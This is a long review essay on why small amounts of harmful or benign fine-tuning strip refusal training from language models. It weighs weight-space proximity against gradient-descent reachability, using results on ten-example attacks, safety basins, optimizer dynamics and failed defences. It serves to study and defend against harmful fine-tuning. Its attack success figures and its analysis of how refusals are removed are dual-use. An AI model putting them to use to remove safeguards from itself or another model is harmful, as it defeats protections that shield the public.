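# Why fine-tuning removes safety training: are unsafe weights close, or easy for gradient descent to reach?

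## The two explanations and how they could be told apart

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model comply again. There are two main explanations for why so little is enough. One is that unsafe weights lie very close to the weights the developers released. The other is that gradient descent finds unsafe weights easily, however far away they are. Anyone trying to build a model that keeps its refusals needs to know which is right, because moving unsafe weights further away would achieve little if gradient descent could still reach them easily.

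### How training changes a model

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a prediction. Even a small modern model has several billion of them. All their possible settings form parameter space, which has one dimension per weight. A model is a single point in that space, and training moves the point.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict enormous amounts of text, which teaches it grammar, facts, programming and much that they don't want it to share. They then give it safety training, using examples and human ratings that favour refusing harmful requests. Any later training, by the developer or a customer, is usually called fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples of compliance with harmful requests, while benign fine-tuning uses ordinary data, such as maths problems or general instructions.

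Most of this training works by lowering a quantity called the loss, which measures error. For text, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. An answer with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step changes the weights w by the rule

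new w = old w − η × ∇L(old w)

where ∇L is the gradient, estimated from a small batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the step goes. Other methods process the gradient before applying it. The general name for such a rule is an optimizer, and the popular optimizers Adam and AdamW rescale the gradient separately for every weight. The gradient also changes as the weights move, and curvature describes how fast it does so.

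### Ten harmful examples

The problem became famous in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten, fifty or a hundred harmful examples, then gave each model 330 new harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. With ten examples, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. Fifty examples raised Llama-2's share to 80.3%, and a hundred did not raise it further. The ten-example run cost less than twenty cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On Llama-2 it took five gradient steps on those ten examples, whereas the safety training had used thousands or millions of data points.

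Fine-tuning without harmful data also weakened safety training. One pass over Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary instructions, raised the same measure from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the ten-example experiment on Llama-2 and found a larger effect. Harmful requests succeeded 0.2% of the time before fine-tuning and 85.2% after. This doesn't really conflict with the earlier Llama-2 figure, because Peng and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, a much looser test than the earlier one, which required GPT-4's top harmfulness score.

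Newer models have the same weakness. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences against harmful fine-tuning to four open models, then trained each defended model on harmful data at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model ended more harmful than it began, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout.

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". This could mean that safety training moves the weights only a short distance, so the distance back is also short. It could also mean that safety training leaves most of the model's underlying mechanisms intact, so later training can reuse them.

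### The explanations stated precisely

In both explanations, unsafe weights are those that make a model comply with harmful requests while keeping its general capability. Zloczower and colleagues set these two conditions for a successful attack. A model with random weights never refuses anything, but it produces gibberish, so the definition has to include capability.

According to the proximity explanation, safety is fragile because some unsafe weights lie a short distance from the safe ones. On this account, refusals would be correspondingly harder to remove if the nearest unsafe weights were ten times as far away, and a model that stays close enough to its starting point should stay safe.

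According to the reachability explanation, safety is fragile because training that starts from the safe weights quickly reaches unsafe ones, however far away they are. Fragility then depends on the path training takes, which is determined by the gradient's direction, the step size, the optimizer, and the curvature of the loss. Changing these should change the fragility, even if every distance stays the same.

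*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other accounts of safety loss, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and that fine-tuning data resembling the safety data does more damage. Either of these could be true under proximity or under reachability.

### What "close" means

The usual measure is L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every weight. Alternatives include the largest change to any single weight and the size of the change relative to the size of the weights. Peng and colleagues used the relative measure when they scaled their random changes to the size of each layer's weights.

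The choice of distance measure can decide whether a model counts as having moved far. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.00005. Kingma and Ba showed in *Adam* (2014) that one step of the original optimizer moves any weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so five steps can shift no weight by much more than 0.00025. But Llama-2 has about seven billion weights, and if every one of them moved that far, the L2 distance would be about 21. This is an upper limit, since Adam takes smaller steps where the gradient is noisy. The same training run therefore looks tiny when measured by the largest change in any one weight, but possibly substantial when measured by L2 distance.

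A distance like 21 also means little without a comparison, such as the distance that harmless training covers. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Anchor* that training on a benign task moved a model further from its starting weights than a harmful run that removed its refusals. If harmless training moves a model further than harmful training does, a short distance alone cannot be what makes a change dangerous.

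Closeness of outputs is a different quantity altogether. Very different weights can produce exactly the same outputs, as Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018), in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, point out. Swap two internal units of a network along with all their connections, and the weights have moved while the behaviour has not changed at all. Researchers usually measure the gap between two models' outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to answers drawn from the first. For a small weight change Δθ, the two kinds of closeness are related by

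KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that records how strongly the outputs respond to movement in each direction. Suppose F has the value 100 along one direction and 0.0001 along another. A step of length 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.5 in the first case and 0.0000005 in the second. The L2 distance is identical and the effect differs a millionfold.

Some evidence suggests that changes in a model's outputs predict what training destroys better than changes in its weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied how models lose old skills while learning new ones. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models, while the size of the weight change did not predict forgetting consistently. They tested the language models on general skills such as programming and common-sense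 reasoning, not on refusals. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation of 0.52, which accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. For safety, the measured change in outputs also depends on the prompts used. A model that has lost its refusals must respond very differently from the original to harmful requests, but it may respond almost identically to everything else.

### Four tests

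The explanations lead to different expectations in four kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Expected if distance explains the fragility | Expected if training dynamics explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weights at random | Refusals fail at about the distance at which training removes them | Refusals survive random changes as large as the trained ones, or larger |
| Train on harmful data while holding the distance fixed | Harmfulness stays level as long as the distance does | Harmfulness keeps rising as training continues |
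| Change the learning rate or optimizer | Refusals fail at about the same distance under every recipe | Some recipes remove refusals at a distance where others leave them intact |
| Change the curvature but not the behaviour | No effect, provided the distance to unsafe weights is unchanged | Harmful training becomes faster, slower or unstable |

None of the four is as clean as the table makes it look.

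Randomly changing a model's weights is a poor way to test whether unsafe weights are nearby. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that if safety depends on only d directions in the space of a model's n weights, a random change puts only about d/n of its squared length into those directions. With seven billion weights and a thousand such directions, that is one part in seven million. So refusals can survive random changes even if unsafe weights lie very close by in some rare direction. The region in which refusals survive is called the safety basin, and *AsFT* (2025) argues that it is much narrower in some directions than in others. Survival would rule out the idea that unsafe weights surround the safe ones on all sides, but there could still be a few unsafe regions nearby. A proximity explanation based on those regions would also have to include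 how training finds them, which is a matter of training dynamics.

Holding the distance fixed is a sharper test, though a positive result would give some support to both explanations. Suppose a model still refuses at a certain distance from its starting weights, and after more training it complies at the same distance. This would show that the nearest unsafe weights are no farther away than that. But distance could not explain why the model refused before and complies now, because it is the same in both cases.

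Comparisons of learning rates are confounded because a higher learning rate usually moves the weights further in the same number of steps. Qi and colleagues saw more safety loss from benign data at higher learning rates, and suggested that larger and less stable updates might be the reason. This result fits either explanation. To favour reachability, an experiment has to compare fine-tuning recipes that move the weights the same distance, or show that the model whose weights moved less lost more safety.

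In many networks, it is easy to change the curvature without changing behaviour. For common types of internal unit, multiplying the incoming weights by ten and dividing the outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. The gradient for the incoming weights becomes a tenth of its old size and the gradient for the outgoing weights becomes ten times larger, so the next training step will move the weights in a different direction. This rescaling also stretches some distances between sets of weights and shrinks others, so an experimenter has to check that the unsafe weights have not simply moved further away.

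### Why both could be true

The two explanations can both be true. Five steps that can each move a weight by about 0.00005 cannot move any weight much more than 0.00025. When so short a run removes the refusals, unsafe weights must have been within that range, so nearness is necessary in this sense. It is not sufficient, because the same range contains an enormous number of other settings and training visits only five. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026) draws this distinction for continual learning in general. Distance sets the minimum amount of training needed, and the training rule determines whether the model can move in the required direction at all. Achille and colleagues had already noted that fine-tuning can fail to reach even nearby tasks.

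The disagreement is therefore about whether closeness or ease of reach matters more, and the two may share a cause. Safety training does not erase the knowledge and fluency from pretraining that a model needs to answer a harmful request. It may leave the internal mechanisms that hold them, called retained circuits, in place but unused. If these circuits exist, a small weight change could be enough to bring them back into use, which would put unsafe weights nearby. Gradient descent would also reach those weights easily, since strengthening an existing mechanism lowers the loss much faster than building a new one.

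Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this picture in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They removed the refusals of six newer models by training each on a hundred harmful examples. A simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activity could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the damaged model, scoring between 0.75 and 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Versions of the models that had never had safety training separated the prompts almost as well, so the distinction seems to come from pretraining. The harmful training had broken the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

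Part of the separation may reflect vocabulary rather than any deeper recognition, since a classifier that saw only which words the prompts contained scored about 0.84. The experiment also concerns only the recognition of harmful requests, whereas the retained-circuits idea requires that the ability to fulfil them survived too. A more direct check is to fine-tune a model that never learned the harmful material in pretraining and so has no such circuits to reuse. If those circuits are what makes safety fragile, ten examples should help an attacker very little.

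## When a nearby solution cannot be reached: the theory

The idea that training can fail to reach a nearby solution comes from an experiment with blurred photographs. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a small network to sort images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. They first blurred every image by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again, then switched to sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs, or passes through the data. If the switch came later than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network still ended with a higher error than one that saw sharp images throughout, up to three times as high.

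The blurred and sharp images showed the same objects with the same labels, so the two tasks were very similar. Upside-down images and pure noise look like more drastic changes than blur, but they did less lasting harm. Networks that started on upside-down images recovered quickly, and those that started on noise suffered less than those that started on blur. The damage appeared under both SGD and Adam. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports the same effect in much simpler networks and attributes it to the depth of the network and the structure of the data.

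Achille, Rovere and Soatto suggested that a network passes through a narrow region of high curvature early in training and then settles in a wide, flat valley. If the data change after that, the network is stuck in the wrong valley. The tasks in the experiment were close, but the experiment does not establish that a good set of weights lay a short L2 distance away.

### Training as noisy descent

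In *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, Achille and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. Because SGD works from small batches, each step follows the true gradient plus a random error. If the steps are very small, the weights behave like a particle that slides downhill while random kicks push it about:

dw/dt = −∇U(w) + √(2D) × n(t)

Here U is the loss plus a small penalty on large weights, n(t) is the random noise, and D is the strength of that noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

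Any path through parameter space is possible in this model, but a path that departs from the downhill direction needs unlikely kicks. Its probability shrinks exponentially with the squared difference between the actual velocity and the downhill pull, added up along the path. Multiplying out that square produces a term for the speed, a term for the steepness of the ground, and a cross term. The cross term adds up to the change in U between start and finish, whatever the route, so it can go in front of the sum over paths:

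p(w_f, t_f | w_0, t_0) = exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w_0)] / 2D) × ∫ exp(−(1/2D) ∫ [½|dw/dt|² + V(w)] dt) dw(t)

The left side is the probability density of being at weights w_f at time t_f when training starts at weights w_0 at time t_0. The exponential in front is the static factor, which depends only on the two end points. The rest is the reachability factor. Its inner integral runs along a single path, and its outer integral adds up all the paths from w_0 to w_f. V(w) stands for ½|∇U|² − D∇²U, where ∇²U is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A path therefore contributes little if it requires fast movement or crosses regions where U is steep.

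Two similar tasks can be out of reach of each other if every route between their solutions crosses a ridge of high loss. The new solution may have a much lower loss, which makes the static factor large, but noise still has to carry the weights over the ridge. By Kramers's law, a standard result in physics, the expected wait grows exponentially with the height of the ridge divided by D. If D is 0.1, a ridge of height 0.5 multiplies the wait by about 150, and a ridge of height 1 multiplies it by about 22,000. The wait can be long even when the solutions are close, because a ridge can be both narrow and high.

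The two factors do not correspond neatly to the proximity and reachability explanations. Achille and colleagues call the static factor a distance, but it compares the heights of two points, not their positions. L2 distance enters through the speed term in the reachability factor. For a path that covers a distance d in time t, that term multiplies the path's weight by at most exp(−d²/4Dt). So in this theory a shorter distance makes a solution easier to reach, but steep ground on the way can outweigh that advantage.

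Achille and colleagues then simplified the formula by averaging over small sideways movements around the most likely path. This replaces U with an effective loss, U + D log|H|, where |H| is the product of the positive curvatures at that point. The paper prints the correction with a plus in some places and a minus in others, but only the plus fits its conclusion that noise makes sharp minima less attractive. If D is 0.1, a hundredfold increase in curvature along one direction raises the effective loss by 0.46. They also showed that the effective loss matches a measure of the task's complexity, which adds how well the model fits the data to how much information its weights must store to do so.

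Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, used this measure to define the distance from one task to another as the extra information a model must learn. They concluded that this distance only limits how easy fine-tuning can be. In their example, tasks with blurred and sharp images are very close but have no likely path between them. They conjectured that a method such as SGD, which takes only small steps, can reach a task if a continuous path of best solutions leads to it, with each solution storing slightly more information than the one before.

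### Tests on image classifiers

Achille and colleagues tested the theory by measuring how long image classifiers took to train. They replaced some of the labels in a dataset with random ones, which a network can only memorise. Training time rose with the number of random labels and followed the predicted curve. Changing the batch size also changed training time as predicted.

They also trained a network on one dataset and fine-tuned it on another, for many pairs of datasets. Fine-tuning took more steps when the calculated distance between the tasks was greater. Going from a complex task to a simpler related one, such as from a hundred classes of photographs to ten, was generally easier than going from a simple task, such as recognising handwritten digits, to the hundred classes. For some pairs, fine-tuning never converged.

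These results mostly support the static factor. The predictions of training time leave out the reachability factor, and the researchers fitted constants such as D to the same measurements. They did not calculate the sum over paths for any network. The evidence that reachability matters is therefore indirect. It consists of the blur experiment and the pairs that failed to converge, all in image classifiers, which are far smaller than language models.

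### Where the model simplifies

The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction and everywhere in parameter space. Achille and colleagues knew this was false but assumed it to keep the mathematics manageable. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes real SGD noise as extremely uneven across directions and dependent on where the weights are. The noise may also produce very large kicks more often than a bell curve would predict. Some researchers attribute these kicks in language models to a few words being very common and most being rare.

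*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) cites work showing that the noise is strongest along directions of high curvature, and treats it as fluctuation of the loss surface instead of an outside force. This changes the numbers, but perhaps not the main conclusion about sharp and flat minima. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) recalculates the escape rates between two valleys with noise that depends on curvature, and finds that training ends up in the flatter valley even more often than it would with uniform noise.

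The simplified formula also assumes that almost all the probability gathers around a few well-separated paths. This assumption has better support. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) assigns each path a penalty and proves that SGD strays far from low-penalty paths only with exponentially small probability. But a language model has billions of weights and may have many paths with similar penalties, which may not be well separated.

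A theory in which random noise slowly moves the weights also doesn't fit harmful fine-tuning well. The ten-example attack on Llama-2 took five steps, which leaves almost no time for noise to carry the weights over a ridge in the loss. If each step used all ten examples, there was no sampling error either.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, nevertheless applied the formula without its speed term to harmful fine-tuning, which starts at the safety-trained model and ends at a model that has learned the harmful examples. Without that term, the formula does not include the distance the weights travel. They concluded that a defender should remove information about harmful text from the model's internal activity, and they trained Llama-2-7b-Chat to turn that activity into something close to random noise.

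After fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, the undefended model had a harmfulness score of 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the learning rate, and the model with the noise defence scored 0.12 or 0.13. A simpler defence, which only raised the model's loss on harmful text, scored 0.74 to 0.77, so it gave no protection. That is consistent with the original formula, in which a bigger drop in loss makes the move more likely. But in later tests on Llama-3.1-8B, by a team that included some of the same researchers, the noise defence and nine others all failed once the attacker varied the learning rate.

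### How many steps are enough

Those later tests come from Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026). In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, they ignored noise and asked how many steps ordinary gradient descent needs. They quote two standard guarantees that depend on the distance d from the starting weights to a solution and on a smoothness constant L. The gradient never changes by more than L times the distance the weights move, so L is at least as large as the greatest curvature of the loss.

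For plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L, the guarantee is that

(L × d)² / ε² steps

are enough for the length of the gradient to fall to ε at some point in the run. Nesterov's method, a version of gradient descent with momentum, has a stronger guarantee when the loss is convex, meaning that it forms a single bowl with no separate valleys. In that case

√(2 × L × d² / ε) − 1 steps

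are enough to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. If L is 1, d is 10 and ε is 0.1, the two formulas give 10,000 steps and 44 steps.

Rosati and colleagues describe these numbers as lower bounds, but their proofs show only that this many steps are enough. A run can finish much sooner. For example, in a bowl with curvature L in every direction, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/L reaches the bottom in one step from any distance.

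Distance and curvature appear together in both guarantees, so a defender could in principle slow an attacker by increasing either one. Rosati and colleagues chose to increase curvature because they doubted that increasing distance would work. Pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, they argue, and earlier attempts to push the weights away from harmful solutions had failed.

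Neither guarantee describes harmful fine-tuning exactly. Real losses are not convex, and the guarantees assume an exact gradient where SGD uses a noisy estimate.

### A distant solution that takes fewer steps

A simple example shows how a distant solution can be easier to reach than a near one. Suppose the loss around a solution is a bowl with curvature c along the direction of travel. The gradient is then c times the remaining distance, so each step multiplies that distance by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. Training succeeds when the remaining distance is 0.1 or less.

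With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent takes 460 steps to get within 0.1 of a solution at distance 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01, because each step removes only half a percent of the remaining distance. It gets equally close to a solution ten times farther away in seven steps if the curvature is 1, because each step then halves the remaining distance.

| | Near solution | Distant solution |
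|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | 1 | 10 |
| Curvature | 0.01 | 1 |
| Steps at learning rate 0.5 | 460 | 7 |
| Steps at learning rate 0.01 | 23,025 | 459 |

The result depends on the optimizer and on what counts as success. The loss starts only 0.005 above its minimum for the near solution and 50 above for the distant one. If success meant a loss within 0.1 of the minimum, the near solution would need no training. If it meant cutting the excess loss to a hundredth of its starting value, the near solution would take 460 steps and the distant one 4. Adam takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the gradient, so it would probably reach the near solution first.

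High curvature along the way to a solution speeds up training, but high curvature in other directions slows it down. This is why higher curvature means more steps in the guarantees, while the solution with higher curvature takes far fewer steps in the example. Gradient descent diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2/L, so the direction with the highest curvature anywhere in the model limits the learning rate for every other direction. A learning rate of 0.5 is safe only while no curvature exceeds 4. If some unrelated direction has a curvature of 100, the learning rate has to stay below 0.02. At 0.01, the distant solution takes 459 steps instead of seven, although its distance and its own curvature are the same.

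The loss slope is probably steep at the start of harmful fine-tuning. A model that refuses harmful requests gives compliant answers a low probability, so the loss on those answers starts high and can fall a lot. Gradient descent would then reach unsafe weights quickly even if they were not especially close.

### Stretching the weights

Distance and curvature also depend on the scale at which a network stores its weights. Suppose an engineer multiplies every stored weight by s and has the network divide by s before using it. The network behaves exactly as before, but every distance between two sets of stored weights is s times larger. A step of a given length changes the weights the network uses by only 1/s as much, so the gradient shrinks by a factor of s and the curvature by a factor of s².

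Stretching the weight coordinates tenfold moves the near solution from distance 1 to 10 and lowers its curvature from 0.01 to 0.0001. It moves the distant solution from 10 to 100 and lowers its curvature from 1 to 0.01. Curvature times squared distance stays at 0.01 for the near solution and 100 for the distant one. For a quadratic loss, this product is twice the difference in loss between the starting point and the minimum, which a change of coordinates does not affect.

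L times squared distance stays the same for the same reason. The guarantee for Nesterov's method depends on this product, so the stretch doesn't change the number of steps. In the guarantee for plain gradient descent, L × d shrinks by a factor of s. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the target ε must also shrink by s to remain equivalent, and the number of steps again stays the same.

Both guarantees allow the attacker to adjust the learning rate to the new units. If the attacker kept it at 0.5 after a tenfold stretch, reaching the near solution would take about 46,000 steps instead of 460. To undo this slowdown, the attacker would have to raise the learning rate to 50.

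A distance or a curvature therefore means little by itself. Knowing that unsafe weights lie at distance 5 doesn't tell us how hard they are to reach unless we also know the curvature and the learning rate. Comparisons within one model are safer, because if a random change and a trained change to the same weights have the same length, they still have the same length after a uniform stretch.

### Same distance, same weights, different cost

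Okanohara's paper takes the separation further by distinguishing whether any weights satisfy both an old task and a new one (compatibility), how far away those weights are (distance), and whether future training can reach them and how difficult that would be (future accessibility). It also separates these from how much past training has stretched or shrunk small differences in the starting weights, which people can easily mistake for a measure of what the model can still learn.

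His simplest example has two weights, x and z, which start at zero. Training can change x but not z. The targets (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally far away, and the loss around each can have the same curvature, but training can reach only (1, 0). So two solutions can match in distance and curvature without being equally easy to reach.

An obstacle can make a solution harder to reach without making it unreachable. Suppose training can change both weights, but x responds to each push only a fraction a as strongly as z does. If we measure effort as the squared strength of the push added up over time, reaching (1, 0) in a fixed time takes 1/a² times as much effort as reaching (0, 1). At a = 0.1, it takes a hundred times as much, although both points are equally far away.

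Okanohara then adds an old task that the model must not forget. The new task needs x + z to equal 1, and the old task needs z to stay at zero. When a is 0.5 and training lasts one unit of time, learning the new task takes an effort of 0.8, but learning it without damaging the old one takes 4. With an effort between 0.8 and 4, the model can learn the new task only by forgetting some of the old one. Similarly, harmful fine-tuning must remove safety training while preserving the model's general capability. If the changes that preserve capability were hard to make, an attacker limited to a small effort would end up with a damaged model.

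These budgets assume that the trainer can push the weights in any direction, but in gradient descent the loss and the optimizer determine the direction. In one of Okanohara's examples, the optimizer moves x at a fifth of the rate of z, and training on the new task ends at x = 1/6, z = 5/6. This solves the new task but harms the old one, even though x = 1, z = 0 would have satisfied both.

The effort needed to reach a solution can also differ between two models with identical weights. Adam, for instance, keeps running averages of past gradients, which affect its next steps. In a toy model where such a stored quantity makes x respond a tenth as strongly, the effort needed to reach (1, 0) rises a hundredfold. This probably matters more to a developer who continues a training run than to an attacker who downloads a model, since released models usually come without the optimizer's stored averages.

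The theory has little experimental support so far. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that a model fails to learn a new task once its remaining capacity falls below a threshold. Okanohara withdrew that claim in September 2026, after another researcher supplied counterexamples. Okanohara also ran a small pilot on networks with eight hidden units, comparing training that kept the optimizer's stored averages with training that reset them. In all five repetitions, the size of the gradient predicted progress over the next twenty steps better than a simple estimate of how strongly the weights would respond to one update. The pilot did not test the full theory, which concerns the easiest route to a target over a whole training run.

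## Random changes to the weights compared with trained ones

The simplest way to look for unsafe weights near a released model is to push its weights in a random direction, without any training, and check whether it still refuses. Peng and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, all open chat models. Close to the original weights, the models refused about as reliably as before. Further out, refusals collapsed over such a short range that a plot of harmful answers against distance looks like a step. The term "safety basin" comes from this study.

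### Measuring the basin

Peng and colleagues created each direction by drawing one random number per weight from a bell curve. They then rescaled the numbers layer by layer, so that a change of size α moved each layer by α times the L2 norm of its weights. Without this rescaling, noise that barely affected a layer with large weights could ruin one with small weights.

They varied α between −0.5 and 0.5 and gave each altered model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. They counted successes with the refusal-phrase test from their fine-tuning experiment. The basin also appeared when a separate safety model judged the answers and when they used a different set of harmful requests. It was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 than in the 7-billion-weight version.

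A model outside the basin may just be broken, as Llama-2 was at α = 0.5 and α = −0.5, where it produced gibberish. At α = −0.25, however, it solved a simple arithmetic problem and complied with a harmful request. At α = 0.25 on the same line, it refused the harmful request and got the arithmetic wrong. So a random change can reach unsafe weights that still work as a language model, but in this example it had to alter every layer by a quarter of its length.

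### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues condensed the basin into one number, which they called VISAGE. If S(α) is the percentage of harmful requests that succeed at α, then

VISAGE = the average of 100 − S(α), for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, leaving out points where S(α) = 100

and they averaged the result over three random directions. Llama-3 came first with 90.4, followed by Llama-2 with 85.3, Mistral with 82.0 and Vicuna with 73.3 (or 77.4 in another of the paper's tables).

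The formula leaves out the points where every request succeeds, so it measures the depth of the basin more than its width. Two models that refuse every request inside their basins and none outside them both score 100, even if one basin is ten times wider than the other.

There is little evidence that VISAGE predicts damage from fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned only two models, Llama-2 and Vicuna. Vicuna had the lower score and ended up slightly worse, but a score with no predictive value would still rank two models correctly half the time.

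| Harmful examples | Llama-2 (VISAGE 85.3) | Vicuna (VISAGE 73.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

Each percentage is the share of 520 harmful requests that succeeded. The gap is at most four points. Vicuna was also the less safe model before fine-tuning, so ranking the models by their original failure rates would have given the same order.

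The VISAGE score depends not only on the weights but also on the system prompt, a standing instruction that many chat models receive before the user's message. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from an earlier version of Mistral without changing the weights, the score fell from 74.1 to 20.8.

### A flat floor that gradient descent may not see

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins in newer models too, but they disagree with Peng and colleagues that the basin shape is unique to safety. Peng and colleagues had drawn that conclusion after testing Llama-2 on three academic subjects and seeing its scores change gradually. Chen and colleagues found basins for general knowledge, maths and coding as well, and the basins were larger in larger models.

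In the Llama and Qwen models tested, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general ability, so a random change big enough to destroy refusals would tend to destroy general ability too. The Mistral model's safety basin was much narrower, so at some distances from the original weights, a randomly altered model has lost refusals but kept its general ability.

The floor of the basin looks flat partly because these tests score each answer as all-or-nothing. Suppose a model's probability of starting with a refusal drops from 0.99 to 0.6. If it always picks the most likely word, it still refuses every time, and its score does not change. Chen and colleagues saw basins mainly with all-or-nothing scores, whereas scores based on probabilities varied smoothly. They don't think all-or-nothing scoring is the whole explanation, because inside the basin the models often reworded their answers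 and still got them right.

This matters for the reachability explanation because gradient descent follows changes in probabilities, which can occur even where the refusal count stays constant.

### Trained changes of the same length

Peng and colleagues also plotted the path of Llama-2's weights as it trained on a hundred harmful examples. Each pass through the data moved the model closer to the edge of the basin, and eventually it left. When they mixed in a hundred safe examples and trained for twice as many passes, the model stayed inside and kept refusing. However, they measured the path in units of the fine-tuning change itself, so the plots don't show whether training moved the weights further than a random change could while leaving the model safe.

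A rough calculation suggests that fine-tuning can remove safety training while moving the weights much less than random noise that usually leaves it intact. Chen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B. They established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the model's safety score unchanged at that size. Over seven billion weights, such noise has a length of about 840. The five-step run that broke Llama-2's safety training with ten harmful examples could move the weights by at most about 21, a fortieth as far. The two models are different, so the factor of forty is only indicative.

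Chen and colleagues also compared random and trained changes within one model, Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it, rescaled the resulting change in weights to the length of the random noise, and moved the model along that direction by varying amounts. After ten steps of harmful training, refusals collapsed quickly along the resulting direction, while maths, coding and general knowledge held up. Training on ordinary instructions gave a direction with a narrower basin than a random direction. The change between Qwen2.5-7B and its developer's long-context version behaved much like random noise.

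Changing the weights by training on harmful data removes refusals, but a random change of the same length does not. AdvBench supplied both the harmful training data and the safety test, so the trained model might refuse more often on requests unlike those it was trained on.

They then used gradient descent to search for the most damaging direction, and found that even the smallest step they tested along it severely damaged the model's abilities. They describe harmful fine-tuning as moving the weights in nearly this direction. Their results don't quite fit that description, since harmful fine-tuning left the model's other abilities intact. It seems to move the weights in a more specific direction that removes refusals and little else.

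A wide basin does provide a mathematical guarantee against every direction, including the worst, but only over a tiny distance. Suppose a model with noise of standard deviation σ on its weights has an average safety score of p. After any weight change of length r, the noisy model scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues give σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The guaranteed score then falls to one half at r = 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 250, so the guarantee covers chosen changes only up to about one 65,000th of the length of the random changes that the model tolerates. A single optimizer step that moves each of seven billion weights by 0.00005 has a length of about 4, which is already far outside it.

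Chen and colleagues propose widening the basin by adding noise to the weights during pretraining. When they tried this on a small GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, the model kept more of its earlier abilities during later fine-tuning. They did not test refusals in that experiment.

### Why random directions miss a small target

Random changes disturb the model much less than trained ones because, as Springer and colleagues calculated, only about d/n of their squared length falls among any d sensitive directions, where n is the number of dimensions. In a random direction of length 1, the squares of the n components add up to 1. Every component has the same distribution, so each square is 1/n on average and any d of them add up to d/n on average. The same holds for any d-dimensional subspace, since a random direction is equally likely to point any way.

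In a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, about one part in eight million of a random change's squared length lies in the sensitive subspace, which is about one part in 2,800 of its length. Noise of 0.01 per weight has a total length of about 900 in such a model, but it moves the weights by only 0.32 within that subspace. A trained change that lay entirely in the subspace would move them just as far within it with a total length of 0.32.

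Trying more random directions barely helps, because the share stays close to d/n with high probability, as Springer and colleagues prove. With 1,000 sensitive directions, it typically varies by about 4% from one random direction to the next. This would explain why Chen and colleagues saw nearly identical curves for different random directions.

The number 1,000 is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real number. Springer and colleagues cite a pruning experiment in which removing about 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, destroyed its refusals. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 240 million. A random change to all the weights puts about 3% of its squared length, or 17% of its length, in those 240 million, so a change that targets only them would be about six times as efficient. The sensitive directions within those weights could still be far fewer.

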